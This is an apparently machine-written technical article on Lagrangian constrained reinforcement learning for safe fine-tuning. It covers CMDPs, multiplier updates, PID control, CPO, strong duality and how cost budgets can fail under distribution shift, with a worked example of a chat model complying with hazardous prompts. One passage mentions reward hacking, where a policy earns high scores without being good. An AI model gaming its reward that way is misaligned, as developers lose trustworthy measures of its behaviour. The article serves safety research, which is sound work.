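# Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning for safe fine-tuning, and whether its constraints survive distribution shift

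## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which an agent tries to maximize its reward while keeping one or more separately measured quantities, called costs, within set limits. The model comes from operations research and control engineering. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, now commonly use it to express safety requirements, such as that a robot should reach its goals with few collisions or that a chat assistant should answer questions with little harmful text. Training can show that a system stays within these limits under training conditions, but the system may exceed them in deployment, where conditions differ.

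### The decision process without constraints

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), illustrates the parts of an ordinary Markov decision process with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition dynamics are the physics of how the room warms and cools, which the thermostat influences but does not control. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

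A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. "On below 70°F, off otherwise" is a policy, though in current research the policy is usually a neural network. An episode starts in a state drawn from some initial distribution and runs for T steps, and the agent's aim is to make its expected return as large as possible:

J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here r(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t, and E averages over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one.

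### Adding a cost and a budget

Suppose the household also wants to hold down its electricity bill. It can define a cost of 1 for every minute the heater runs and allow an average of 20 such minutes an hour. The cost then has an expected total of its own, J_C(π), which has the same form as J_R(π) with cost in place of reward, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost budget, here 20 if each episode lasts an hour and the household does not discount future costs. If there are several costs, each has its own budget. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget. In a cold week the best feasible policy may leave the room below 70°F for part of the hour, because no amount of extra reward makes up for exceeding the budget.

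The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and poses the problem as minimising one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Many of the applications came from communication networks. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes how ATM networks, which carried voice, video and data together, let a session sign up for guaranteed bounds on delay and data loss. Under the contract, these bounds held only if the sender kept its average and peak traffic within agreed limits. Whether a learned policy stays within its cost limits depends on its inputs in much the same way, but usually no contract specifies the conditions.

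### Why safety researchers keep cost apart from reward

An alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − w·c for some fixed weight w. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) argues against this, partly because a designer can't tell before training which weight will produce the level of safety she wants. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. The household with the thermostat can compare 20 minutes an hour with its bill, but it can't work out how many minutes a penalty of 0.3 per minute will produce without first solving the whole problem.

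Their other reason is that a weight that yields safe behaviour at the end of training does not ensure that the agent stays within limits while it is learning. This matters most for machines that learn by acting in the real world, and less for a language model whose practice responses never reach a user.

The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is generous, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine, which is the Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

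Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. Unlike a penalty, a threshold can express this. They also conjecture that rules about what to avoid carry over between tasks better than rules about what to achieve. For example, "do not strike a person" applies whatever a robot is building.

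Critics answer that somebody still has to specify the cost function, and that a mistake there can be as dangerous as a mistake in the reward, so the method only moves the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. Developers then don't have to write the cost by hand, but a learned cost has its own errors. It also somewhat weakens the case for budgets, because a neural network's harmfulness score has no natural unit, whereas people can count collisions or heater minutes. A budget on the average score has to be translated before anyone can say how much harm it permits.

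### Fine-tuning a language model from human feedback

Developers usually fine-tune language models on learned scores, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes the three-stage recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a pretrained model on example questions and answers, so that it responds as an assistant instead of merely continuing text. Next, they train a reward model on human preferences. Finally, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

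The preference data consist of comparisons because, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) notes, annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give each an absolute score. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If people saw two responses to a prompt x and preferred y_w to y_l, the model gives that choice the probability

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

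and R is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of them changes no prediction. This is harmless for a reward, but a budget needs a fixed zero point. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), which brought the CMDP into language-model fine-tuning, therefore had annotators label each response safe or unsafe as well as rank it, and used the labels to set the zero point of a separate cost model.

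The reinforcement learning stage usually maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The reference policy π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained policy assigns to a response and the probability π_ref assigns to it. It is zero when the two models agree. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to π_ref. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalty preserves linguistic competence and prevents reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that earn high scores without being good.

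In ordinary RLHF, β is typically a fixed weight, which makes the KL term the kind of penalty that Ray and colleagues criticised. The KL term also isn't a safety constraint, because it penalises distance from the old model rather than unsafe behaviour. If the old model answers dangerous questions, the new one can keep answering them in the same way without penalty.

### One step for a chat model, many for an agent

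In most of this work, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode then ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one. It is also known as a contextual bandit. There are no later steps to discount, so J_C(π) is the average cost of the policy's responses to prompts from the training distribution.

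A tool-using agent or a moving robot takes many steps. Zhang and colleagues describe a language-model agent that can call tools as well as write text, and that sees only part of the state of the world, such as a search result or a user's message. Each action can change what the agent encounters next, and costs accumulate. The last row of the table gives possible costs for each case.

| | Thermostat | Chat model | Tool-using agent |
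|---|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | Prompt | Files, pages and messages, seen in part |
| Action | Heater on or off | Whole response | Text or a tool call |
| Dynamics | Room warms or cools | None: the episode ends | Tools return results, files change |
| Reward | 1 near the target | Reward model's score | Task success, sometimes partial credit |
| Possible cost | Minutes of heating | Harmfulness score | Unauthorised changes |

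### Four kinds of constraint

The budget in a standard CMDP applies to an average, but researchers also study other limits. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations, among them expected-cost, chance and hard constraints. The CVaR constraint appears in the overview by Ray and colleagues. In the definitions below, C stands for the total cost of one episode:

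- An expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d, limits the average cost over episodes, and single episodes may exceed d.
- A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, limits how often the cost may exceed d.
- A CVaR constraint (for conditional value at risk) limits the average cost over the worst given fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%.
- A hard constraint sets a limit that every response, action or visited state must respect.

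A suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost constraint imply a chance constraint, but *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two are still not equivalent. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that experimenters can only estimate even the expected cost, by averaging over a finite number of trial episodes.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

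J_C(π) is an average over particular starting states and dynamics, calculated with a particular cost function. If any of these changes, J_C(π) can change even though the policy stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use, and researchers call the unfamiliar situations out-of-distribution. In this sense, the guarantees of constrained training are "distribution-dependent", a phrase from *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026).

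The simplest kind of shift is a change in inputs. The thermostat learned in a mild autumn and now starts its mornings in a freezing room, or a chat model receives prompts on subjects its training set did not cover. The dynamics can also change, so that the same action in the same state has different consequences. For example, if somebody leaves a window open, the heater must run longer to produce the same warmth. Kwon and colleagues study a medical case in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals for new patients whose bodies respond differently, but cannot observe the traits that cause the difference.

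The remaining kind is a cost measure that no longer tracks harm. If the electricity company doubles its evening price, the heater may still run for 20 minutes an hour while the bill rises. A cost model may likewise give a harmful response a low score because its style is unlike anything the annotators judged. Tomashevskiy (2026) describes a similar problem in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, warning that shift can invalidate the learned relationship between states, actions and constraint signals.

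Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide shifts more finely, according to which of five components changes: the initial states, the observations, the policy's implementation (the mechanism that produces the agent's actions, as distinct from the policy that training optimises), the dynamics or the reward mechanism. They compared three learning algorithms in small grid worlds and also drew on published benchmarks, and no single method did best under every change. Success against one shift is therefore weak evidence of success against another. A chat model that gives one response per prompt has no dynamics to change, so its main risks are new inputs and a failing cost measure. An agent faces both of these risks as well as changed dynamics.

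Some kinds are also easier for an operator to notice than others. If inputs or dynamics change but the cost measure still works, an operator who records costs during use can see the average rise above d. If the cost measure itself has failed, the recorded average may stay within budget, and the operator would need an independent measure of harm to detect the problem.

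## How does a Lagrange multiplier enforce a cost budget during training?

A Lagrange multiplier enforces a cost budget through an adjustable penalty, like the collision penalty in OpenAI's self-driving example. Training raises the penalty when measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when cost is below the budget.

### The Lagrangian

The method combines reward, cost and budget in one expression, the Lagrangian:

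L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The bracket is the amount by which average cost exceeds the budget. If there are several costs, each has its own multiplier, budget and bracket. The original constrained problem is then equivalent to

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

This is a game between two players. The first picks a policy to make L large, and the second sees that policy and picks λ to make L small. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so the second player can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is under budget, the bracket is negative and a positive λ would increase L, so the second player chooses λ = 0 and L is just the reward. L is therefore minus infinity for an over-budget policy and equal to the reward for a feasible one, so the first player should choose the feasible policy with the highest reward.

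A training algorithm can't raise λ to infinity whenever the policy exceeds the cost budget, so it updates the policy and λ in small steps, changing the policy to increase L and λ to decrease it. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so each update to λ adds a multiple of J_C − d, the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. This is called primal-dual training because, in optimisation, the policy's parameters are the primal variables and λ is the dual variable.

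### One training step

In its common form, a step runs as follows:

1. The current policy produces a batch of episodes or responses, and the program records their rewards and costs. The average cost is an estimate of J_C.
2. The program estimates two advantages for each action. The reward advantage A_R is how much more reward the action brings than the policy usually earns from that state, and the cost advantage A_C is the same comparison for cost.
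3. It combines them as A_R − λA_C and updates the policy, making actions with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.
4. It sets λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate.

The maximum in step 4 keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. Some implementations update the multiplier before the policy.

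The sample code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the SafePO software library's documentation, also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ. Without this division, a large multiplier would produce a large and possibly destabilising change in the policy. At λ = 7.39, reward has a weight of about 0.12 and cost a weight of about 0.88 after the division.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of a chat model's prompts are hazardous. Complying with a hazardous prompt has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, while refusing has a reward of 4 and no cost. Answers to the other prompts have no cost. The budget is an average cost of 0.02 over all prompts, so the model may comply with at most one in five hazardous prompts. The reference model complies with half of the hazardous prompts, and the KL weight β is 1.

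For a fixed λ, the best policy has a closed form. On a given prompt, training should maximise

Σ π(y)·[r(y) − λc(y)] − β Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over responses y. Define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp( (r(y) − λc(y)) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) − λc(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the objective reduces it to

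β log Z − β·KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π* is the best choice. Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model, and training can only approach π* by gradient steps.

In the example there are just two responses. Dividing their probabilities removes Z:

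π(comply) / π(refuse) = (0.5 / 0.5)·exp(10 − λ − 4) = exp(6 − λ)

With no penalty, the odds of compliance are e⁶, about 403 to 1, so the model complies with 99.75% of hazardous prompts. Its average cost is 0.0998, five times the budget. Meeting the budget requires 20% compliance, or odds of 1 to 4, so exp(6 − λ) = 1/4 and λ = 6 + ln 4 ≈ 7.39.

The training program has to find this number. The table shows the multiplier rule with η = 40, assuming for now that the policy reaches its optimum after every change in λ.

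| Step | λ | Compliance on hazardous prompts | Average cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.75% | 0.0998 | +3.19 |
| 1 | 3.19 | 94.3% | 0.0943 | +2.97 |
| 2 | 6.16 | 45.9% | 0.0459 | +1.04 |
| 3 | 7.20 | 23.1% | 0.0231 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 7.33 | 21.0% | 0.0210 | +0.04 |

The first penalty of 3.19 barely changes behaviour, because complying still scores almost three points more than refusing. Behaviour changes most as λ passes 6, the difference in reward between complying and refusing before the penalty.

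Raising the learning rate η speeds up convergence only to a point. Near the solution, raising λ by 1 lowers average cost by about 0.016, so each step multiplies the remaining error in λ by 1 − 0.016η. At η = 40, each step shrinks the error to about a third of its previous size. Above η = 125, the factor is below −1 and λ never settles. At η = 200, the first step raises λ to almost 16 and cuts compliance to nearly zero, and the penalty then swings between too large and too small.

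### The multiplier as a price

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". λ is measured in reward per unit of cost. In the example, raising the budget by 0.001, which permits one more compliant answer per thousand prompts, would improve the best achievable objective by about 0.0074.

The multiplier λ is 7.39. Of this, 6 is the extra reward for a compliant answer over a refusal, and 1.39 comes from the KL penalty. The reference model complies half the time, but the budget holds compliance at 20%, so a looser budget would also let the policy move back towards the reference. Without the KL penalty, λ would be exactly 6. The best policy would then comply with every hazardous prompt if λ were below 6 and refuse every one if it were above 6, so no fixed λ would single out 20% compliance.

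If the best policy without any penalty is already under budget, the multiplier is zero. If rewards are ten times as large, and everything else in the objective is scaled to match, the multiplier is ten times as large. A multiplier that worked for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

### RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adapted the multiplier method, which is much older than deep learning, for neural-network policies. Its algorithm, RCPO, subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step, so the agent learns from r − λc. One value network, or critic, predicts the total of this penalised reward. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, and the convergence proof relies on this ordering.

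"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, RCPO, against fixed penalties on six simulated robots, with average motor torque limited to less than 25%. On the swimming robot, a fixed penalty weight of 0.1 gave 32.8% torque and a reward of 16.5, and a weight of 100 gave 2.4% torque and a reward of 11.7. RCPO reached 24% torque and a reward of 72.7. However, three of the six RCPO policies ended slightly over the limit, by as much as 1.7 percentage points. On the two-legged walker, a policy trained with no penalty met the limit and earned a reward of 3,364, compared with 592 for RCPO.

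PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues introduced with Safety Gym in 2019, applies the same idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits each update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, on one batch of data. Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian in 18 environments, allowing an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. With ordinary PPO's reward and excess cost each set to 1, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 for reward and 0.026 for excess cost.

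The constrained agent nearly met the budget but lost a lot of reward. Its normalised reward was 0.0 with Doggo, a four-legged robot that learned to walk under ordinary PPO. A low cost can mean that the agent has learned to do very little.

PPO-Lagrangian is still a standard baseline, and Kwon and colleagues counted it among the strong ones in their 2026 diabetes study. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues used the same alternating updates to fine-tune a language model. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues kept the multiplier rule but replaced PPO with a newer fine-tuning algorithm.

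### Lag, overshoot and PID control

The table above shows the case where the policy adapts completely to each new λ. In practice, the policy adapts only partly before λ changes again.

Suppose each update closes only a tenth of the gap between the policy's current log-odds of complying and the best log-odds for the current λ. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. Training starts from the reference model, with η = 40 as before. After four steps λ has reached the correct value of about 7.4, but the model still complies with 77% of hazardous prompts. λ keeps rising because cost is still over budget. It peaks at 14.8 after nine steps, twice the correct value, when compliance has just fallen below 20%. Compliance then drops to about 1% before λ falls far enough for it to recover.

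Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained this behaviour with control theory. The ordinary multiplier rule is an integral controller, because λ is a running total of past overspending. A running total goes on growing until the overspending stops, so λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, they showed that a continuous version of the method obeys the equation of a damped oscillator:

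ẍ + Aẋ + η·g(x)·∇g(x) = 0

Here x stands for the policy's parameters, g(x) for the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, and ∇g(x) for the gradient of g. The dots mark rates of change over training. The matrix A supplies the damping, and with too little damping the cost swings above and below the budget.

Their remedy was to add two terms to the rule:

λ = max( 0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂ )

Δ = J_C − d is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the budget. I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous step, or zero if cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D set the strengths of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, which give PID control its name. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary rule.

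The proportional term responds immediately to overspending and drops to zero when the overspending stops. In the oscillator equation, it adds K_P·∇g·∇gᵀ to A, which can increase the damping but never reduce it. The derivative term responds to rising cost even when the policy is still within budget. In the slow-moving example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 100 while keeping K_I at 40 lowers the peak of λ from 14.8 to 11.1 and raises the lowest compliance from 1% to 13%.

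Stooke and colleagues found that under the ordinary multiplier update rule, cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. Adding proportional control damped these swings. Making the integral term much stronger also suppressed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the final reward fell.

Their method also rescales the cost gradient so that reward and cost influence the policy equally at λ = 1. With this change, training ran almost the same way whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

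### CPO: a new multiplier for every update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) avoids the lag by keeping no multiplier from one step to the next. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start each update from the current policy π_k and look for a nearby policy that

maximises E[A_R] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The first condition requires the new policy's predicted cost to stay within the budget. The second limits its average distance from the previous policy, whereas the KL penalty in fine-tuning measures distance from the original model. The algorithm solves a simplified version of this problem, which yields multipliers for that update alone. It then shortens the step if the new policy fails a check against the sampled data. If no permitted step would bring the current policy within budget, the algorithm ignores reward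 and reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method that kept its multiplier from one update to the next. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The primal-dual policy stayed roughly within its budget until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350. The penalty it needed then rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting with a very high multiplier kept a simpler robot within its budget, but could greatly reduce its reward.

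CPO also comes with a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. It also assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly, which it can't do with a neural network and a limited sample.

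In the Safety Gym tests by Ray and colleagues, CPO exceeded the cost budget by 0.593 times as much as ordinary PPO did, compared with 0.026 times for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO also earned about three times PPO-Lagrangian's reward, but a policy that exceeds its budget does not solve the constrained problem. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's result to approximation errors and suggested that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 experiments had used to make CPO more cautious, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

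### Recent tests of multiplier tuning

A learned penalty, like a fixed one, still needs tuning, because someone must choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another software library, setting either too high can leave the agent with little reward, and setting them too low can leave it over its cost budget.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test, and its expanded version covers 2,480 training runs across eight simulated navigation and running tasks. The researchers trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best of these with the ordinary rule and a PID rule at two cost limits per task. The best multiplier and the best method both varied with the task and the limit.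 Results also varied widely between repeated runs, so a method that met its limit on average could still produce individual policies that broke it.

In the four navigation tasks that the study covered first, the ordinary rule for learning the multiplier matched the best fixed multiplier in two and beat it in the other two. The researchers attributed this to the different path that learning takes when the penalty changes during training. A designer who uses the rule also doesn't have to train 25 policies to find a good penalty.

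The case for PID control is harder to judge. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with the derivative term switched off, so their results are weak evidence of how a carefully tuned controller would perform. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes a rival controller, varied the derivative strength on two driving tasks. The violation rate ranged from 51% to nearly 100% on the first task and was above 99% at every setting on the second. *LOCU* (2026) reports a similar problem in a task with several constraints, where only a narrow range of settings kept costs steady near their limits. Both papers promote alternatives, which is a reason to look for weaknesses in PID control, but their results show that the robustness Stooke and colleagues found with a single constraint does not extend to every task.

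A language model's practice responses reach no user, so the developer can tolerate some oscillation and choose among the versions saved during training. Spoor and colleagues also raise the possibility of training to a stricter limit than the one that applies. Either way, the developer has to measure the chosen policy's cost again, because a nearly correct multiplier doesn't guarantee that the policy is within budget. In the slow-moving example, the multiplier was almost exactly right after four steps, while average cost was still nearly four times the budget.

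## When does the method reach a policy that meets its budget?

Training ends at a policy within budget only if some multiplier makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one and the updates settle instead of circling the solution. Duality theory shows that such a multiplier exists under mild conditions. Whether the updates settle depends on the algorithm, and the theoretical guarantees are much weaker for the algorithms developers use in practice.

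### Weak and strong duality

For a fixed λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach:

D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

This is the dual function, D(λ). Let P* be the highest reward of any feasible policy. D(λ) is never below P*, because a feasible policy has J_C ≤ d, so the penalty term either adds to its reward or leaves it unchanged. This property is called weak duality, and it holds for every constrained problem. The duality gap is the amount by which the lowest value of D(λ), reached at a multiplier λ*, exceeds P*. Strong duality means that the gap is zero.

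The chat model from the previous section, without its KL penalty, shows how a gap can arise. Hazardous prompts make up 10% of the total, complying earns 10, refusing earns 4, and the budget is 0.02. Suppose the developer could only choose between complying with every hazardous prompt and refusing every one. Refusal is the only feasible choice, and it earns an average of 0.4 from these prompts. D(λ) is the larger of 0.4 + 0.02λ and 1 − 0.08λ. Its lowest value is 0.52, at λ = 6, so the gap is 0.12. If the model may also choose at random, it can comply with 20% of hazardous prompts, which uses the whole budget and earns 0.52, leaving no gap.

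### The need for a strictly feasible policy

Strong duality usually also requires Slater's condition: some policy must keep its cost below the budget by a margin ξ greater than zero. The margin limits how large the multiplier has to be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the bound

λ* ≤ (P* − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

where π̄ is the strictly feasible policy. In the example, π̄ can be the policy that always refuses. Its margin is 0.02 and it earns 0.12 less than the best feasible policy, so λ* is at most 6, which is its exact value.

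A budget of zero leaves no margin, since no policy can have a negative cost here. If the KL penalty is restored, the odds of compliance are exp(6 − λ), which is positive for every finite λ, so training would keep raising the multiplier without ever reaching the budget. A developer can test for strict feasibility by training a policy on cost alone, ignoring reward, and checking whether its cost falls below the budget.

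### Why strong duality holds for CMDPs

A CMDP is not convex in the policy, so the standard strong duality result for convex problems does not directly apply. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 if it opens a gate and then walks through. One policy always does both, and another does neither. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that opens the gate half the time and, when the gate is open, walks through half the time. This policy earns 0.25 on average, while the average of the two original policies' rewards is 0.5.

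The problem becomes convex if it is written in terms of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. These discounted visit frequencies are

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Expected reward is then Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. The permitted frequencies also obey linear equations, because the agent can't leave a state more often than it enters or starts there. Maximising expected reward within the cost budget is therefore a linear programme.

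For any two policies, some third policy produces the average of their visit frequencies. For the robot, that policy opens the gate half the time, always walks through an open gate, and earns the missing 0.5. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, used this property to prove strong duality for CMDPs with bounded rewards and a strictly feasible policy. They showed that mixing visit frequencies makes the best achievable reward a concave function of the budgets, and a known theorem then gives a duality gap of zero. The result does not extend to budgets that must hold under the worst of several possible dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of that case with a nonzero gap.

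### The error that a neural network adds

The proof allows any policy at all, whereas training searches only among those that a particular network can represent. Paternain and colleagues assumed that the network can imitate every policy closely: in each state, the differences between its action probabilities and the target's add up to at most ε. The lowest point of the network's dual function then falls short of P* by at most

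(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁·B)·ε / (1 − γ)

B₀ is the largest possible reward per step, B is the largest possible cost per step, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. At γ = 0.99, the last factor multiplies ε by 100.

Paternain and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that had to cross a river in a grid world and avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly for each multiplier, the gap vanished. When they forced the policy to treat blocks of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn the task. They also concede that commonly used networks often can't approximate every policy. Many robot controllers output only the mean and variance of a bell curve over actions, so they can't concentrate probability on two separate actions.

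### Why the right multiplier may not give a feasible policy

When the duality gap is zero, the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ* equals the best reward achievable within the budget, but a policy that attains this maximum may still exceed the budget. In the chat example without the KL penalty, all compliance rates give the same Lagrangian value at λ = 6, including those that break the budget.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simple patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. It solves the task by choosing between its two available moves at random. With a multiplier for each region, however, the agent returns to base whenever it can if both multipliers are below 1. If one region's multiplier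 is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays permanently in that region. If both equal 1, every location gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

This is common in CMDPs. Once λ is fixed, the penalised problem is an ordinary decision process, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but constrained problems often need randomisation. When they do, feasible and infeasible policies must earn the same penalised reward at λ*, so maximising that reward doesn't guarantee a feasible policy. Ding and colleagues call the belief that a fixed penalty can replace the constraint the "scalarization fallacy".

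### Averages and final checkpoints

During training, λ moves back and forth across its correct value, and the policy switches each time. In the patrol task, no policy along the way met the requirements, but the agent's time in each region averaged a third over the whole run. A chat model could comply with every hazardous prompt for a fifth of its training steps and refuse them all for the rest. Its average cost would be exactly on budget, but the version saved at the end would be either far over budget or needlessly restrictive.

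Most guarantees for primal-dual training concern such averages. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to save every intermediate policy and pick one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that individual saved policies may badly violate the constraint. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't help, because the resulting network does not generally behave like an average of the policies.

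Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating it during use. They prove that the agent's long-run average then meets the constraints. This suits a chat model less well than a patrol robot, which can make up a shortfall later, because refusing one user does not undo a harmful answer to another. The operator of a chat model would also have to measure cost continuously. Developers of language models normally deploy a single checkpoint, so they need last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the solution.

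### Regularisation and optimistic updates

The KL penalty in fine-tuning removes the ties, so each λ has exactly one optimal policy, given by the closed form in the previous section. The optimal policy for the correct λ meets the budget.

The updates can still fail to settle, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ and nothing damps the multiplier's own movement. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the difficulty with the game in which one player picks x to maximise xy and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, the ordinary updates are

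x ← x + αy,  y ← y − αx

Each simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so the iterates spiral outwards. At α = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles about every 140 steps.

An optimistic update replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, extrapolating from the gradient's latest change. If both players use this update with α = 0.1, the distance eventually shrinks by about 0.5% a step instead.

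Ding and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for two methods of solving CMDPs. One uses optimistic updates, and the other uses regularisation, which adds a term that rewards randomness in the policy and another that discourages large multipliers. In their experiment, ordinary primal-dual training ended with a policy that violated the constraint, while both new methods met it. The PID rule hardly oscillated but earned much less reward. Ding and colleagues also showed that training to a slightly stricter constraint can remove the remaining violation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) extended the regularised method to any number of constraints, assuming that the algorithm knows the exact value of each policy.

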